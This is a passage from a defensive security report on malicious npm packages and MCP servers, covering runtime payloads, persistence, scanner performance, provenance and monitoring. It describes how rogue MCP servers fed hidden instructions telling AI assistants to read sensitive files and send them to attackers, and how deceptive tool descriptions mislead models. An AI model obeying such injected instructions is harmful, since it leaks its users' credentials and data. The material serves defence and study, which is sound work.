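A separate npm change may do more against this kind of spread. GitHub plans to stop tokens that bypass two-factor authentication from publishing directly, starting around January 2027. According to Datadog Security Labs, the worm could republish packages with a stolen npm token only if the token had this bypass. The change would limit the worm even where victims still allow scripts, but it would not have blocked keyv 6.0.0, which came from the project's real release process.

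npm's developers listed earlier attacks as reasons for the new defaults in their request to Node.js, but the list overstates what those defaults can prevent. It includes the event-stream attack of 2018 and the hijacking of the chalk and debug libraries in 2025, which both ran malicious code when an application loaded the library. As OpenSourceMalware's *npm v12* (2026) notes, a compromised library that is already part of an application needs no install script.

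npm made clean versions of several packages the default again, but Unit 42 warned that the malicious versions remained in lockfiles, caches and build images. A computer that installs from one of these can get the worm again. Upgrading to npm 12 doesn't undo a script that has already run either, and Chainguard advises rebuilding affected systems instead of only removing the package.

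## Code that runs when the server is used, and how access persists

npm 12 blocks install scripts by default, but it does nothing about code that runs later. People install an MCP server in order to use it, so malicious code can wait until a library loads, the server starts or the model calls a tool. The attacker's access may then end when the user closes the AI application, or it may survive the removal of the package.

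### Import, server start and tool call

Code with an import trigger runs as soon as any program loads the package. That program could be an MCP server added to a host, a developer's tests, or a build step. Loading one library usually loads the libraries it depends on too. Some programs load a library only when they need it, so a malicious library that serves one rarely used tool might not load for weeks.

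Code with a start trigger runs when someone or something launches the server's command. On a user's machine, the host usually does this when it opens. The server's libraries normally load at the same time, so the difference between import and start triggers matters mostly on developers' computers and build servers, which may load a library many times without ever launching the server.

Code triggered by a tool call runs only after several more steps. The host has to launch the server and collect its tool descriptions, the user has to ask for something that leads the model to pick the malicious tool, and in hosts such as Claude Desktop the user also has to approve the call.

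OSV's *MAL 2026 4207* (2026) describes a group of packages that avoided this limitation by stealing credentials on every tool call. One publisher uploaded ten npm packages over about two days in May 2026, all posing as MCP servers with security tools for cryptocurrency developers. They stole wallet keys, SSH keys and other credentials through a `postinstall` script, and searched for them again each time the model used a tool. npm 12 would have skipped the script by default, but the tool calls would still have run the theft code. The repeated searches could also find credentials created after installation.

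### Why the model's caution made no difference

In September 2025, Zhao and colleagues tested whether hosts or models would stop a malicious server. They built twelve demonstration servers, one for each type of attack they had identified, and installed them locally. The hosts were Claude Desktop, the code editor Cursor and a program the researchers made with the open-source framework fast-agent. They ran each attack 15 times on each of ten pairings of these hosts with GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting a new conversation each time. A trial succeeded if the server achieved its aim and neither the host nor the model stopped it.

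Malicious start-up code and malicious tool code each succeeded in all 150 trials across the ten pairs. Code in data sources and prompt templates also succeeded in every trial on the six pairs that did not involve Cursor. The researchers have no results for these two attacks on the Cursor pairs.

Zhao and colleagues explain that hosts don't check whether a server's behaviour matches what it claims to do. The model could not do this check itself, because the start-up code ran before the model received any information about the server, and the model was never given the code of the tools it called.

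Attacks that relied on misleading text had much more varied results. A deceptive tool description succeeded every time with GPT-4o on fast-agent and never with the same model on Cursor. When the researchers gave fast-agent Cursor's system prompt (the standing instructions a host gives its model), the success rate fell to 6.7%, or one trial in 15. Better instructions or a more cautious model can therefore help against misleading text, but neither can stop code already running in another process.

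The experiment doesn't show how often people would fall victim to such a server, because the researchers installed the servers themselves. It also doesn't show how often a model would choose a malicious tool in ordinary use. The finding about start-up code should hold for newer models, since it follows from the order in which the host does things, but it would probably change if the host ran its servers in a sandbox that blocked the harmful action.

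### The dforge-mcp release of September 2026

`@dforge-core/dforge-mcp` is a legitimate MCP server on npm. On September 9, 2026, an attacker released a version that opened a remote shell when a host launched the server. The security company CloudSEK investigated the attack, and Infosecurity Magazine summarized CloudSEK's September 20 report.

The project used trusted publishing, which npm introduced to replace long-lived publishing tokens. As Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains, the maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository, and which workflow file in it, may publish the package. A workflow is a list of steps that GitHub runs automatically, such as building and testing the code. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.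 An attacker has no permanent npm token to steal, but anyone who can change the workflow may be able to publish.

The attacker could already add code to the project's main branch. CloudSEK could not determine how, but suspects that a malicious extension or package had infected a developer's machine. The attacker used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes in all. They changed three lines so that any new code on the main branch started the release workflow, and 14 minutes later they rewrote the workflow so that it could publish without human involvement.

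The attacker's first release, 0.2.20, broke the package's installation. Version 0.2.21 worked and remained the latest version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds. Its provenance was valid because GitHub had built it from the project's repository, and the public build record lists the attacker's commit.

The malicious addition was a single line in a 99 KB file. It loaded three further stages, the last of which was a general-purpose remote shell that deleted its own file from disk while running. CloudSEK named the loader GHAPPIER. It ran when somebody launched the server, so a computer that had installed 0.2.21 but never started it did not run the loader.

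A waiting period for new releases would have worked well here, since 0.2.21 was the latest version for 35 minutes and pnpm's default wait is 24 hours. People who had already received the bad version were still at risk after those 35 minutes. A lockfile can keep a project on 0.2.21, and CloudSEK recommends treating any lockfile that names this version as a sign of possible infection. All the stages were still available for download five days after the withdrawal. When CloudSEK published its report, OSV, GitHub's advisory database and the maintainer had not issued a warning, so a check against those databases would have found nothing wrong.

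CloudSEK found no evidence that the attack had compromised any organization, but it found GHAPPIER in at least 65 public repositories belonging to 22 accounts. A second payload, in another victim's repository, exactly matched PolinRider, a campaign that OpenSourceMalware has followed since March 2026. Other researchers attribute PolinRider to North Korea, but CloudSEK's check did not confirm this. The second payload read its settings from an Ethereum transaction that cost about 20 cents, so defenders had no domain or server to shut down.

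The dforge-mcp attacker needed access to the project's repository. Bloom Security found more than 1,500 other packages that an attacker could have published to without such access. npm identified the trusted repository by name, so if the maintainer had renamed or deleted it, a stranger could register the old name and publish. GitHub announced a fix on October 2, under which a trusted publishing configuration expires after 48 hours if nobody has validated it. Bloom says it is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw.

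### Attacks that don't need install scripts

In August 2026 an attacker published hundreds of npm packages within 48 hours, and none needed an install script. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* put the total at 788. The names looked like random misspellings or slopsquatting, in which an attacker registers package names that AI coding assistants tend to make up. AI agents might also install such packages. Bloom estimates from data on dozens of organizations that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies, and usually without any review.

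OpenSourceMalware analyzed one of the packages, `checkout-mobile-bnpl`, which posed as a payment library for mobile apps. Developers who followed its README loaded it with one ordinary line of code, and the last line of the package's main file then loaded a helper file. The helper downloaded a program for the computer's operating system and started it in the background. If all three download addresses failed, the helper could assemble the program from DNS records, which normally store information about internet domains. A marker file kept the helper from repeating this for just over six hours.

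Another researcher identified the final program as Sliver, a remote-control framework for security testers that criminals also use. OpenSourceMalware had not confirmed this, but it advised treating any computer that had imported one of the packages as possibly compromised. The packages did not pose as MCP servers, but an MCP server that depended on one of them would have started the infection the first time a host launched it.

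The attack on `@kolbo/mcp` in the same month did involve an MCP package. On August 10, Sonatype's *Six npm Packages Use Ethereum Transactions to Retrieve Malicious Payloads* (2026) identified version 1.57.1 as one of three legitimate packages that attackers appeared to have hijacked. Three other packages had contained the same payload from the start. In the hijacked packages, the attackers added a loader to the end of an existing file and left most of the working code unchanged. Sonatype does not specify what triggers the loader in `@kolbo/mcp`, but code in that position normally runs as soon as a program loads the file.

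The loader decoded two internet addresses, a main one and a backup, from an Ethereum transaction. It then fetched more code, which it could run inside the existing Node.js process or as a separate detached process. The wallet address matches one from Contagious Interview, a campaign that researchers link to North Korea.

A third example, `indexed-btree`, imitated `sorted-btree`, a legitimate library for keeping data in order. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026), the attackers hid the loader in `set()`, the method a program calls to store a value, so importing the library was not enough to start the malware. TecnoAndroid's *indexed-btree* adds that the loader ran only when a program passed `set()` a particular key. The malware then sent details of the computer to Slack and Telegram and fetched its next stage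 from a test version of the Ethereum network. It could also delete its own files and remove the trigger from the library's code.

The package had nearly two million downloads a week, but that figure doesn't show how many applications ever used the right key. If the key was unusual, most copies may never have done anything. The Hacker News says the campaign may have earned its operators 109 ETH, then worth about €231,000. Global Security Mag says researchers found this amount in wallets connected to the operation, and that it did not necessarily come from the package.

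Checkmarx, which analysed `indexed-btree`, regards it as evidence that attackers have responded to npm 12. Darren Meyer of Checkmarx told Global Security Mag that they had moved the malicious code so that it runs when the package is used instead of when it is installed. That is plausible, but the dates don't prove it. The attackers first uploaded the package on June 18, before npm 12 came out, although GitHub had announced the change that month. Attackers were also using runtime payloads well before then, in the three Python packages of October 2025.

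Install-time attacks also continued. On July 11, attackers published a malicious version of jscrambler, a tool for protecting JavaScript code, that used a `preinstall` script (The Hacker News, *Compromised jscrambler 8.14.0 npm Release Drops Rust Infostealer During Install*, 2026). The keyv worm did the same in August, starting with packages that together had more than 500 million weekly downloads (Raj, *NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads*, 2026). These examples don't show what share of attacks uses each method, but they support the conclusion that attackers regularly use runtime triggers and that some have probably chosen them because more users now block scripts.

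### How long the attacker keeps access

The simplest runtime shell lasts as long as the server process. When the user quits the host, the server stops, and any connection that only this process was using closes. The runtime shell in `@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server` had this limit, as did any code that the `@kolbo/mcp` loader ran inside the server's process, unless it started something else. The connection can still last for days, because many people leave a chat program or code editor open that long.

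The attacker gets access back the next time the host opens, because most hosts follow what Zhao and colleagues call a "configure once, run always" model. The attacker doesn't need to hide anything on the computer, since the user has already pasted the necessary entry into the host's configuration file. The host may also restart the server's process if it is killed, so the user should remove or disable the entry before stopping the process.

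Malicious editor extensions can persist in the same way. In January 2026 an attacker published a Visual Studio Code extension that claimed to be an assistant from Moltbot, a popular open-source AI agent project that had no official extension for that editor. According to The Hacker News' *Fake Moltbot AI Coding Assistant on VS Code Marketplace Drops Malware* (2026), the extension ran whenever the editor opened and installed ScreenConnect, a legitimate remote desktop program, configured to connect to the attacker's server. The attacker could then control the computer without a reverse shell, through software that many companies use for technical support.

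Launch settings that fetch the newest release let whoever controls the package deliver new code, but they can also remove a malicious version. A host that fetched the newest dforge-mcp release at each launch would have moved from the malicious 0.2.21 to a later version automatically, whereas a project with 0.2.21 in its lockfile would have stayed on it. Updating or downgrading does not stop a separate program that the malicious version has already started.

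That program may be a detached process, which can keep running after both the host and the installer exit. The August packages started their payload this way. A detached process normally ends when the computer restarts. Until then, a search of the disk may not find it, because a running program can sometimes delete its own file, as the dforge-mcp shell did. Anyone checking a computer therefore needs to look at its running processes before restarting it.

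### Rogue servers in the host's configuration

Malware from one package can add a new MCP server to the user's hosts. Researchers at the security company Socket found this in SANDWORM_MODE, a February 2026 campaign that used 19 npm packages with names similar to those of popular tools such as Claude Code. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* describes how the packages worked.

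The packages behaved like the tools they imitated, but importing one started a hidden loader that immediately stole credentials. A second stage ran 48 to 96 hours later on ordinary computers and without delay on automated build servers. It added a rogue server to the configurations of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Windsurf and the Continue extension for Visual Studio Code. Uninstalling the package did not remove these entries, so a host that launched every server in its configuration would have loaded the rogue one at each start.

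The rogue server fed hidden instructions to the AI assistant, telling it to read sensitive files and send their contents to the attacker. A cautious model could refuse them, but it could do little about the server's own code, and a configuration entry for a local server can launch any program the user can run. The approval window that the protocol's maintainers require for one-click setup may not appear, because the malware edits the configuration file directly.

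SANDWORM_MODE also installed a Git hook, a script that Git runs automatically when certain events occur. The hook could download or start the malware again, so deleting the package and the rogue server was still not enough. Socket advised victims to check their Git hooks and templates, and to look for unfamiliar entries in the `mcpServers` section of each AI tool's configuration.

### The Claude Code extension of October 2026

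Malware can also use the operating system's own ways of starting programs, which don't depend on a host. A tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code editor extension did this in October 2026. The extension was not an MCP server, but a local server runs with the same user permissions and could have done most of the same things.

Cursor's extension marketplace distributed the malicious versions, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, on October 29. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that distribution lasted from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, about 11 hours. Cursor estimated that at most 5,000 users were affected.

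OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) analysed version 2.1.313 of the extension and found that the attacker had inserted 66 lines before its normal code and left the rest unchanged. The package had no install scripts. The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, even if the user had not started a conversation with Claude.

The code added the attacker's key to `authorized_keys`, the file that lists the SSH keys accepted for logging in to the user's account. It then tried to turn on the computer's SSH service and opened a reverse tunnel, an outgoing SSH connection to the attacker's server through which the attacker could connect back to the SSH service on the victim's computer. Like a reverse shell, the tunnel gets past most firewalls, but the attacker can't run commands until they log in through it.

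The code used a different method on each system to restore the tunnel after a restart. On macOS it created a LaunchAgent, a file that tells the system to start a program when the user logs in, and gave it a name that looked like one of Apple's. On Linux it added an instruction to run at startup. On Windows it tried to create a scheduled task called SysMon, and if that failed it put a script in the user's Startup folder. If the connection dropped, the code tried to reconnect after about a minute. The scripts were outside the extension's folder, so uninstalling the extension left them in place.

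Most attempts to gain remote login failed. Turning on SSH requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Macs and Windows machines. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) also explains a bug found by the macOS security company Phorion. The code tried to check whether Remote Login was off without the rights needed for that check, got an error, and skipped the step that would have turned it on. Macs whose users had already enabled Remote Login were still open to the attacker.

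The rest of the code worked well enough to install the key and the startup files on many machines. It also sent the attacker the computer's name and public IP address, the user's Git email address, and the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like passwords or keys. These variable names would have helped the attacker choose which computers to search first.

Reports disagreed at first about where the extension came from. OpenSourceMalware and Phorion attributed the copy they examined to Open VSX, a public marketplace for editor extensions. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputed that Open VSX had been compromised, and Cursor confirmed that its own marketplace had carried the malicious versions. Microsoft found no malicious version in its marketplace or on npm. Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH* reports that Anthropic's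 systems and staff laptops had not been compromised, and that Cursor had not explained how the attacker got in.

Cursor had the hosting company shut down the attacker's server, which stopped the tunnel. The planted key does not depend on that server, so it could still let the attacker in if they found another way to reach the computer's SSH service. Affected users should check `authorized_keys` for an entry labelled `svc-telemetry` and remove the startup files as well as the extension. Cursor published cleanup scripts and recommends rebuilding the computer if they don't work. It also advises using a different, trusted device to change every password and key that was on the machine.

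### Install-time and runtime payloads compared

A single package can contain both kinds of payload, as `@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server` did.

| | Install-time payload | Runtime payload |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The package manager runs a lifecycle script, a native build or a Python source build | A program imports the package, a host starts the server, or the model calls a tool |
| Frequency | Usually once per installation, and again after an update or reinstallation | At each import, server start or tool call, unless the code limits itself |
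| Duration of access | Until the process or connection ends, or longer if the code adds a startup entry or a rogue server | Until the server stops, then again at the next launch, or longer through a detached process, startup entry or rogue server |
| Who is reached | People and build servers that install the package with scripts or source builds allowed, even if they never start it | People and programs that use the package, even if they block install scripts |
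| What blocks it | npm 12's defaults, refusing Python source builds, or a waiting period that outlasts the malicious release | Keeping to a version known to be clean, a sufficient waiting period, or a sandbox that restricts files and network access |
| Traces | Script entries or build files in the package, and processes or connections that start during installation | Changes in ordinary source files, and processes or connections that start from the server or another program using the package |
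| Traces of added persistence | New startup files, SSH keys, Git hooks or host configuration entries | The same, but they may appear days after installation |

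## What scanning before use catches and misses

Anyone could have examined many of the malicious packages described so far before installing them. A reader could have found the attacker's address in the source code of `@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server`, but the one-line change to dforge-mcp was harder to spot. Whether a scan finds such code depends on what the scanner reads and how much of the package it runs.

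### Four ways to examine a package

The simplest method compares a package's name and version, or a fingerprint of its files, with a list of known malware such as OSV. This works equally well for install-time and runtime payloads, but someone has to report the package first, and the list can lag by weeks, as it did for the three malicious Python packages of October 2025. Attackers can also produce new variants cheaply. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used commercial language models to write harmful tools for about one to three cents each, and a program rejected any that were too similar to an earlier one.

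Rule-based scanners search the code for suspicious patterns, such as an install script or a path that carries data from a password file to a network connection. But harmless programs use the same functions. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* that the Node.js function that runs a build script can also open a reverse shell. The scanners also examine only the code they are given, so they do poorly with code that a program assembles or downloads while running.

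A language model can read the same files and judge whether the code fits the package's stated purpose. It can recognize harmful code that no rule describes, but it is slower and its verdict may change from one scan to the next.

A test run shows what the package does. OpenSSF's *Package Analysis* runs each new upload in a sealed container and records its network traffic and system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start a process or make a connection. Disguising the code doesn't help the attacker much, because the connection still appears in the record. *Catching the Silent Threat* describes how researchers at the security company SafeDep found a fake npm package this way. They started from a suspicious address in the network record and traced it back to a `postinstall` script.

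A test run records only the code it triggers. Installing a package triggers an install-time payload, but a payload that runs on import requires the test to load the package, one in the start-up code requires it to launch the server, and one inside a tool requires it to call that tool. PipCanary, a tool for checking Python packages, installs them in a sandbox and then tries to load them, so it covers the first two cases. It looks for suspicious file access, so it might miss a reverse shell that connects out without touching a sensitive file.

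| Method | What it examines | Install-time payload | Runtime payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-malware list | Names, versions, file fingerprints | Detectable once somebody has reported it | Detectable once somebody has reported it |
| Rules over source code | Code and package description files | Often easy to flag, because install scripts are declared in one place | Detectable if the code is in the package and matches a rule |
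| Language model | Code and the package's stated purpose | Detectable if the model reads the script and the file it starts | Detectable unless the harmful part arrives later |
| Test run | Processes, connections, file access | Normally runs during the test | Runs only if the test loads the package, starts the server or calls the right tool |

All four methods have to cover the package's dependencies too.

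### How scanners perform on npm packages

Guo and colleagues ran 11 detection tools, some in several versions, on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. The table gives the results for four of the tools.

| Tool | Method | Malicious packages caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | Rules | 89.9% | 97.0% |
| Packj | Rules | 98.7% | 50.4% |
| Packj | Test run | 95.5% | 56.8% |
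| SocketAI | Language model | 44.4% | 98.2% |
| IntelGuard | Language model with examples of known malware | 93.8% | 98.2% |

Packj caught nearly everything because it flags any use of a sensitive function, and it flagged most of the harmless packages as well. SocketAI and IntelGuard used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI's instructions told the model to challenge its own suspicions, which often talked it out of correct verdicts, whereas IntelGuard gave it similar known malware to compare with. (Guo and colleagues rebuilt SocketAI from its published description, so the commercial service may do better.)

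Nearly half the packages in this test were malicious, so the figures in the last column are better than they would be in ordinary use. GuardDog wrongly flagged about 180 of the harmless packages, or 2.5%. If one package in a thousand were malicious, then among 100,000 packages GuardDog would catch about 90 of the 100 malicious ones and raise some 2,500 false alarms. The number of false alarms might be lower, since the harmless packages in the test were popular ones, which tend to trigger more alarms than average.

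The results may not carry over to MCP servers with runtime payloads. The attack used an install script in 72% of the malicious packages. Two of GuardDog's 22 rules, one for install scripts and one for suspicious links, produced over 90% of its detections, and GuardDog caught only 7% of the packages that build and execute code while running. Only 63 of the 6,420 malicious packages contained a reverse shell. The collection of packages ends in 2025, before npm 12 gave attackers a reason to move away from install scripts.

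### Tests on malicious MCP servers

Several companies offer scanners made for MCP, and Zhao and colleagues tested two of them in 2025. They wrote a program that combined harmful and harmless components into 120 malicious servers, ten for each of their twelve attack types.

The first scanner, mcp-scan from Invariant Labs, caught four of the 120. It mainly examines tool descriptions, and all four had misleading ones. It flagged none of the servers with malicious start-up code.

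Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard uses a language model to read a server's configuration and source code. It caught all ten servers with malicious start-up code, seven of ten with malicious tool code and eight of ten with dangerous launch settings. It did much worse on misleading text, catching four of ten servers with deceptive tool descriptions and two of ten whose tools returned manipulative output. The results for start-up code and tool code are the most relevant to reverse shells, and they are encouraging.

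These results need some caution. The generator had only seven pieces of malicious start-up code to choose from, so some of the ten servers in that group must have shared the same malicious code. All 120 servers were malicious, so the test can't measure the false-alarm rate, and a scanner that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old, and a current one might well find more.

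A scan with AI-Infra-Guard took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50, so scanning all 16,000 public servers that existed in August 2025 once would cost about $8,000. A large registry could afford that, but rescanning servers at every new release would cost much more.

mcp-scan has a more awkward problem. It has to launch a server to get its tool descriptions, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan is finished. Someone who scans a suspicious local server on an ordinary laptop may open the reverse shell that they are trying to avoid. A scanner of this kind belongs on an isolated machine that holds no real credentials.

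Cisco's mcp-scanner did no better. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered the source code of 31 real MCP servers to imitate a compromised package. They ran only the scanner's pattern-matching rules, on the tool list that a server sends to the host. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3% of the 1,140 other sessions, so a flag was no evidence that an attack had taken effect. The 16.3% isn't a pure false-alarm rate, because some of those sessions involved an altered server whose harmful code didn't act.

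The score was low because 52 of the 82 malicious variants changed only what the server did and left its tool list unchanged, and no rule about tool descriptions can catch those. In the other 30, the harmful instructions were worded differently from the phrases in the rules. Cisco's scanner can also use a language model, but King and colleagues left it switched off, so this result applies only to that setting.

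Hu and colleagues tested scanners that read code as well. They ran six detection methods, including VirusTotal, Semgrep, Cisco's scanner and Tencent's, on 1,300 purpose-built malicious tools and 5,727 real tools into which they had inserted harmful functions. They report that the methods had high rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. The 13 types of harmful function included file theft and downloads of remote programs but not reverse shells, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well scanners detect reverse shells.

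Scanners raise false alarms partly because of what they count as a finding. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran code analysis on 222 popular Python projects that implement MCP servers and found weaknesses in 191 of them, with 15,962 findings in total. The most common were missing authorization checks and exposed information. These are mistakes by honest developers, and a person looking for a backdoor would have to read past an average of more than 80 findings per affected project. Scanners that use a language model can also raise false alarms. According to *VIPER-MCP* (2026), MCPSafetyScanner often treated a tool's ordinary access to files or processes as evidence of compromise.

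There is more data on scanners for agent skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads for a particular task. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's skill scanner flagged 73 of 80 malicious skills, but also 33 of 60 harmless ones. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a Cisco scanner with different settings flagged only 1.1% of the harmless skills and 2.5% of the malicious ones. Much of the difference probably comes from how many alerts were needed to count a skill as malicious. Different scanners also rarely flag the same skills. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five of them on 27,111 skills, and all five flagged the same skill only 33 times. Skills are mostly text, so these figures don't apply directly to MCP servers, whose backdoors are in the code.

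### Safety labels in MCP directories

Many people never run a scanner themselves and rely on the directory where they found the server. *Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested three directories, Smithery.ai, MCP.so and Glama, by submitting a server built to look malicious. Its only tool, a weather tool, called a function whose name differed by one missing letter from that of a harmless function at the top of the file. Blank lines pushed the called function far down the page. The README described the server as a simulation of malicious behaviour.

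All three directories accepted the server without a warning. Smithery.ai marks servers as "scanned" after its automated tools inspect them. Glama gives each server a security label, and it labelled this one "safe to use".

The test is weaker than it sounds because, for ethical reasons, the suspicious function was an empty stand-in. A scanner that analyzed the code correctly would have found nothing harmful. The result shows that nobody at the three directories read or acted on the README, which contained the clearest evidence. It doesn't show that Glama would have passed a working reverse shell.

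The label still matters because people trust it. Song and colleagues also asked 20 participants, mostly developers, researchers and students, to choose servers from a mock directory, and 15 picked at least one malicious server. At least 14 said that star ratings, verified icons and similar assurances made them less careful. The directories also linked to projects on GitHub instead of hosting the code, so an owner could change the code after the label appeared.

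### Three alerts in public records

On September 9, 2025, an OpenSSF test run flagged version 2.0.0 of `mcp-server-everything` on npm. The name suggests an imitation of Everything, a demonstration server from the protocol's maintainers, although the record doesn't identify a target. According to OSV, the package contacted a suspicious domain and ran commands associated with malware. Three days later, GitHub issued its own advisory, which recommended treating any computer with the package as fully compromised. The alert therefore seems to have been right, but the record doesn't include the domain or the commands. A defender could block the package but wouldn't know from the record what to look for on a machine that had already run it.

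Another alert that was later withdrawn came from Amazon Inspector, Amazon's scanning service, which flagged four versions of the npm package `@euqns/nudge-mcp` in May 2026. The reasoning in OSV's *MAL-2026-4387* (2026) looks convincing at first. During installation, a setup file sent several web requests to a fixed address on Vercel, a hosting service that anyone can use, and Amazon's text states that an MCP tool has no legitimate reason to do this. The alert is dated May 22. OpenSSF's collection imported it early on May 26 and withdrew it about twelve hours later.

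The record gives no reason for the withdrawal. Withdrawal doesn't prove that the package was harmless, but a false alarm is still the most likely explanation. A small developer might well host a service on Vercel and have the setup file register each new user with it. The evidence in the alert isn't enough to distinguish that from malware reporting a new victim.

In the third case, GitHub listed `sort-btree`, which claimed to be a library for keeping data in order, as malware on June 17, 2026. Amazon's scanner examined it three weeks later. OSV's *MAL-2026-6063* (2026) records that the scanner's rules matched a few keywords in files compressed onto a single line, including the name of the Node.js module that starts other programs. The analysis found no install script, no attacker's address and no proof that the code did anything harmful, and it passed the package to a human reviewer. If GitHub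 is right, an automatic check that required firm evidence would have let the package through.

### Why a clean result expires

A clean result applies only to the version scanned, and the host may later start a different one. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol gives clients no built-in way to check whether a server's code has changed since the user approved it. Pinning the exact version helps, as long as the dependencies are pinned too.

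The library node-ipc, which lets programs on one computer exchange messages, shows how a safe dependency can become malicious. In May 2026 somebody published three malicious versions, 9.1.6, 9.2.3 and 12.0.1. According to The Hacker News, they were the first releases in 21 months and came from a listed maintainer's account that had never published the package before. The attacker had probably taken over the account through an expired email domain. The code had no install script. It ran as soon as a program loaded the library, and it stole passwords and keys.

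The malicious code in versions 9.1.6 and 9.2.3 ran everywhere, so a test that loaded the library could have caught it. In version 12.0.1, it ran only if the program loading the library was in one location the attacker had chosen in advance. A test on any other machine would have found nothing, however long it lasted. Reading the code was more likely to expose it, because the attacker had added a large block of heavily disguised code to the end of a file. A reviewer could have found that suspicious without knowing what it did.

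In July 2026 attackers compromised beta versions of two packages from the company Joyfill, again with code that ran on import. The Hacker News reports that the final stage was a remote-control program that did not run on computers whose names suggested build servers or test machines. The earlier stages had to fetch that program using transactions on public blockchains, so a test run could probably still have recorded the unusual connections.

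The Joyfill attackers could also replace the final stage without publishing a new version. Pinning the version or rechecking the package's fingerprint doesn't protect against this, because the files on the user's disk stay the same while the code they download changes.

Other payloads wait before acting, as the second stage of SANDWORM_MODE did for 48 to 96 hours on ordinary computers. Few test runs last that long, so some testers try to provoke hidden behaviour instead. One small open-source tool, documented on pkg.go.dev, loads each package under three simulated operating systems to trigger code meant for only one of them. But it can't reproduce a specific victim's computer. Guo and colleagues give two averages, 39.5% and 51.7%, for how often the tools in their study caught packages that check their environment before acting. Both rates are poor, but few attackers used such checks, and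 80% of the malicious packages used no evasion technique at all.

### What provenance proves

Provenance is a signed statement of where and how a package was built. On npm, it can link a release to a specific GitHub repository, commit and automated build. This helps detect an attacker who steals a publishing token and uploads altered files from another computer, because that release would have either no provenance or provenance that points to the wrong source.

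Provenance doesn't help if the repository itself contains the malicious code. The build system then builds the malicious source and signs an accurate statement about it, as happened with dforge-mcp 0.2.21 and keyv 6.0.0. An author who intends harm from the start can get valid provenance in the same way. Provenance also doesn't cover code that a package downloads after installation.

Provenance is most useful for showing a reviewer which source to read. For a pinned MCP server, the reviewer can compare the commits behind the old and new releases. If a package that has always had provenance suddenly lacks it, the reason is also worth investigating. For packages without provenance, Datadog Security Labs describes a related warning sign, a mismatch between the dependency lists on GitHub and in the registry. This can appear when an attacker adds a malicious dependency only to the published copy.

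### Waiting before installing a new release

A waiting period, such as pnpm's default of 24 hours, protects users without requiring them to detect anything. It gives researchers and automated scanners time to find a bad release and the registry time to remove it.

How long to wait depends on how quickly people find malicious releases. One day would have been ample for dforge-mcp 0.2.21 but too short for `@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server`. A week would have been long enough for both. The wait has to start when each version is released, not when the package first appears, because a backdoor may arrive in a later update, as it did in both cases.

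Delaying installation of new releases can protect against install-time payloads even if everybody does it, because projects such as Package Analysis run new uploads without waiting for users to install them. A delay is less useful against a payload that runs only on a chosen computer or after a particular tool call. Automated scanners may never trigger such code, so the first warning may come from a victim. If nobody notices the backdoor for a month, waiting a week gives little protection.

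Waiting periods are easy to combine with the other methods. After its test run, for example, PipCanary warns about packages uploaded during its cool-down period. The main drawback is that security fixes also arrive late, so teams need a way to let an urgent version through, preferably after somebody has read its changes.

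## What a reverse shell looks like to a monitor

A backdoor has to go through the operating system to start a shell or open a connection, and a monitor records those actions on the machine where people use the package. The records help only if the monitor collects the right events and a person or a rule checks them.

### The records

A process record contains the program's name, arguments, user account, start time and parent, which is the process that started it. Tetragon is an open-source Linux monitor, and its *Use Cases* documentation describes one such record for every program start and another for every exit. By following the parents, an analyst can trace a shell back to the MCP server that started it, and from there to the host. Operating systems reuse process numbers, so Tetragon also gives each process a unique identifier that links its records.

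A connection record links an outside address and port to the process that opened the connection. In one of Tetragon's examples, somebody fetches a web page with the download tool curl, and the monitor records curl starting, connecting to port 80, sending 73 bytes, closing the connection and exiting. A reverse shell also begins with a process starting and opening a connection, but the connection may stay open for days.

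File records show which process read or wrote which file. A busy computer produces too many to keep, so Tetragon can filter them inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and report only writes to one particular file, for example. The filter matches the file name that the program used, so it can miss access to the same file through another name.

Some files are worth watching constantly because they make programs start automatically or let somebody log in. They include scheduled jobs, shell start-up files, the `authorized_keys` file for SSH and the configuration files in which hosts list their MCP servers. The *Default Rules* for Falco, another open-source Linux monitor, cover changes to scheduled jobs and shell start-up files, and Falco also has a rule for new SSH keys. Falco loads none of these rules by default, so an administrator has to add them. According to Falco, the rule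 for shell start-up files may miss attacks because it ignores changes made by shells themselves, which are common.

A defender can add a similar rule for the hosts' configuration files. The host, the user's text editor and some installers have ordinary reasons to write to these files, but a write by any other program is worth checking. The rule could have exposed the rogue servers that the SANDWORM_MODE packages added.

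### Collecting records in the kernel

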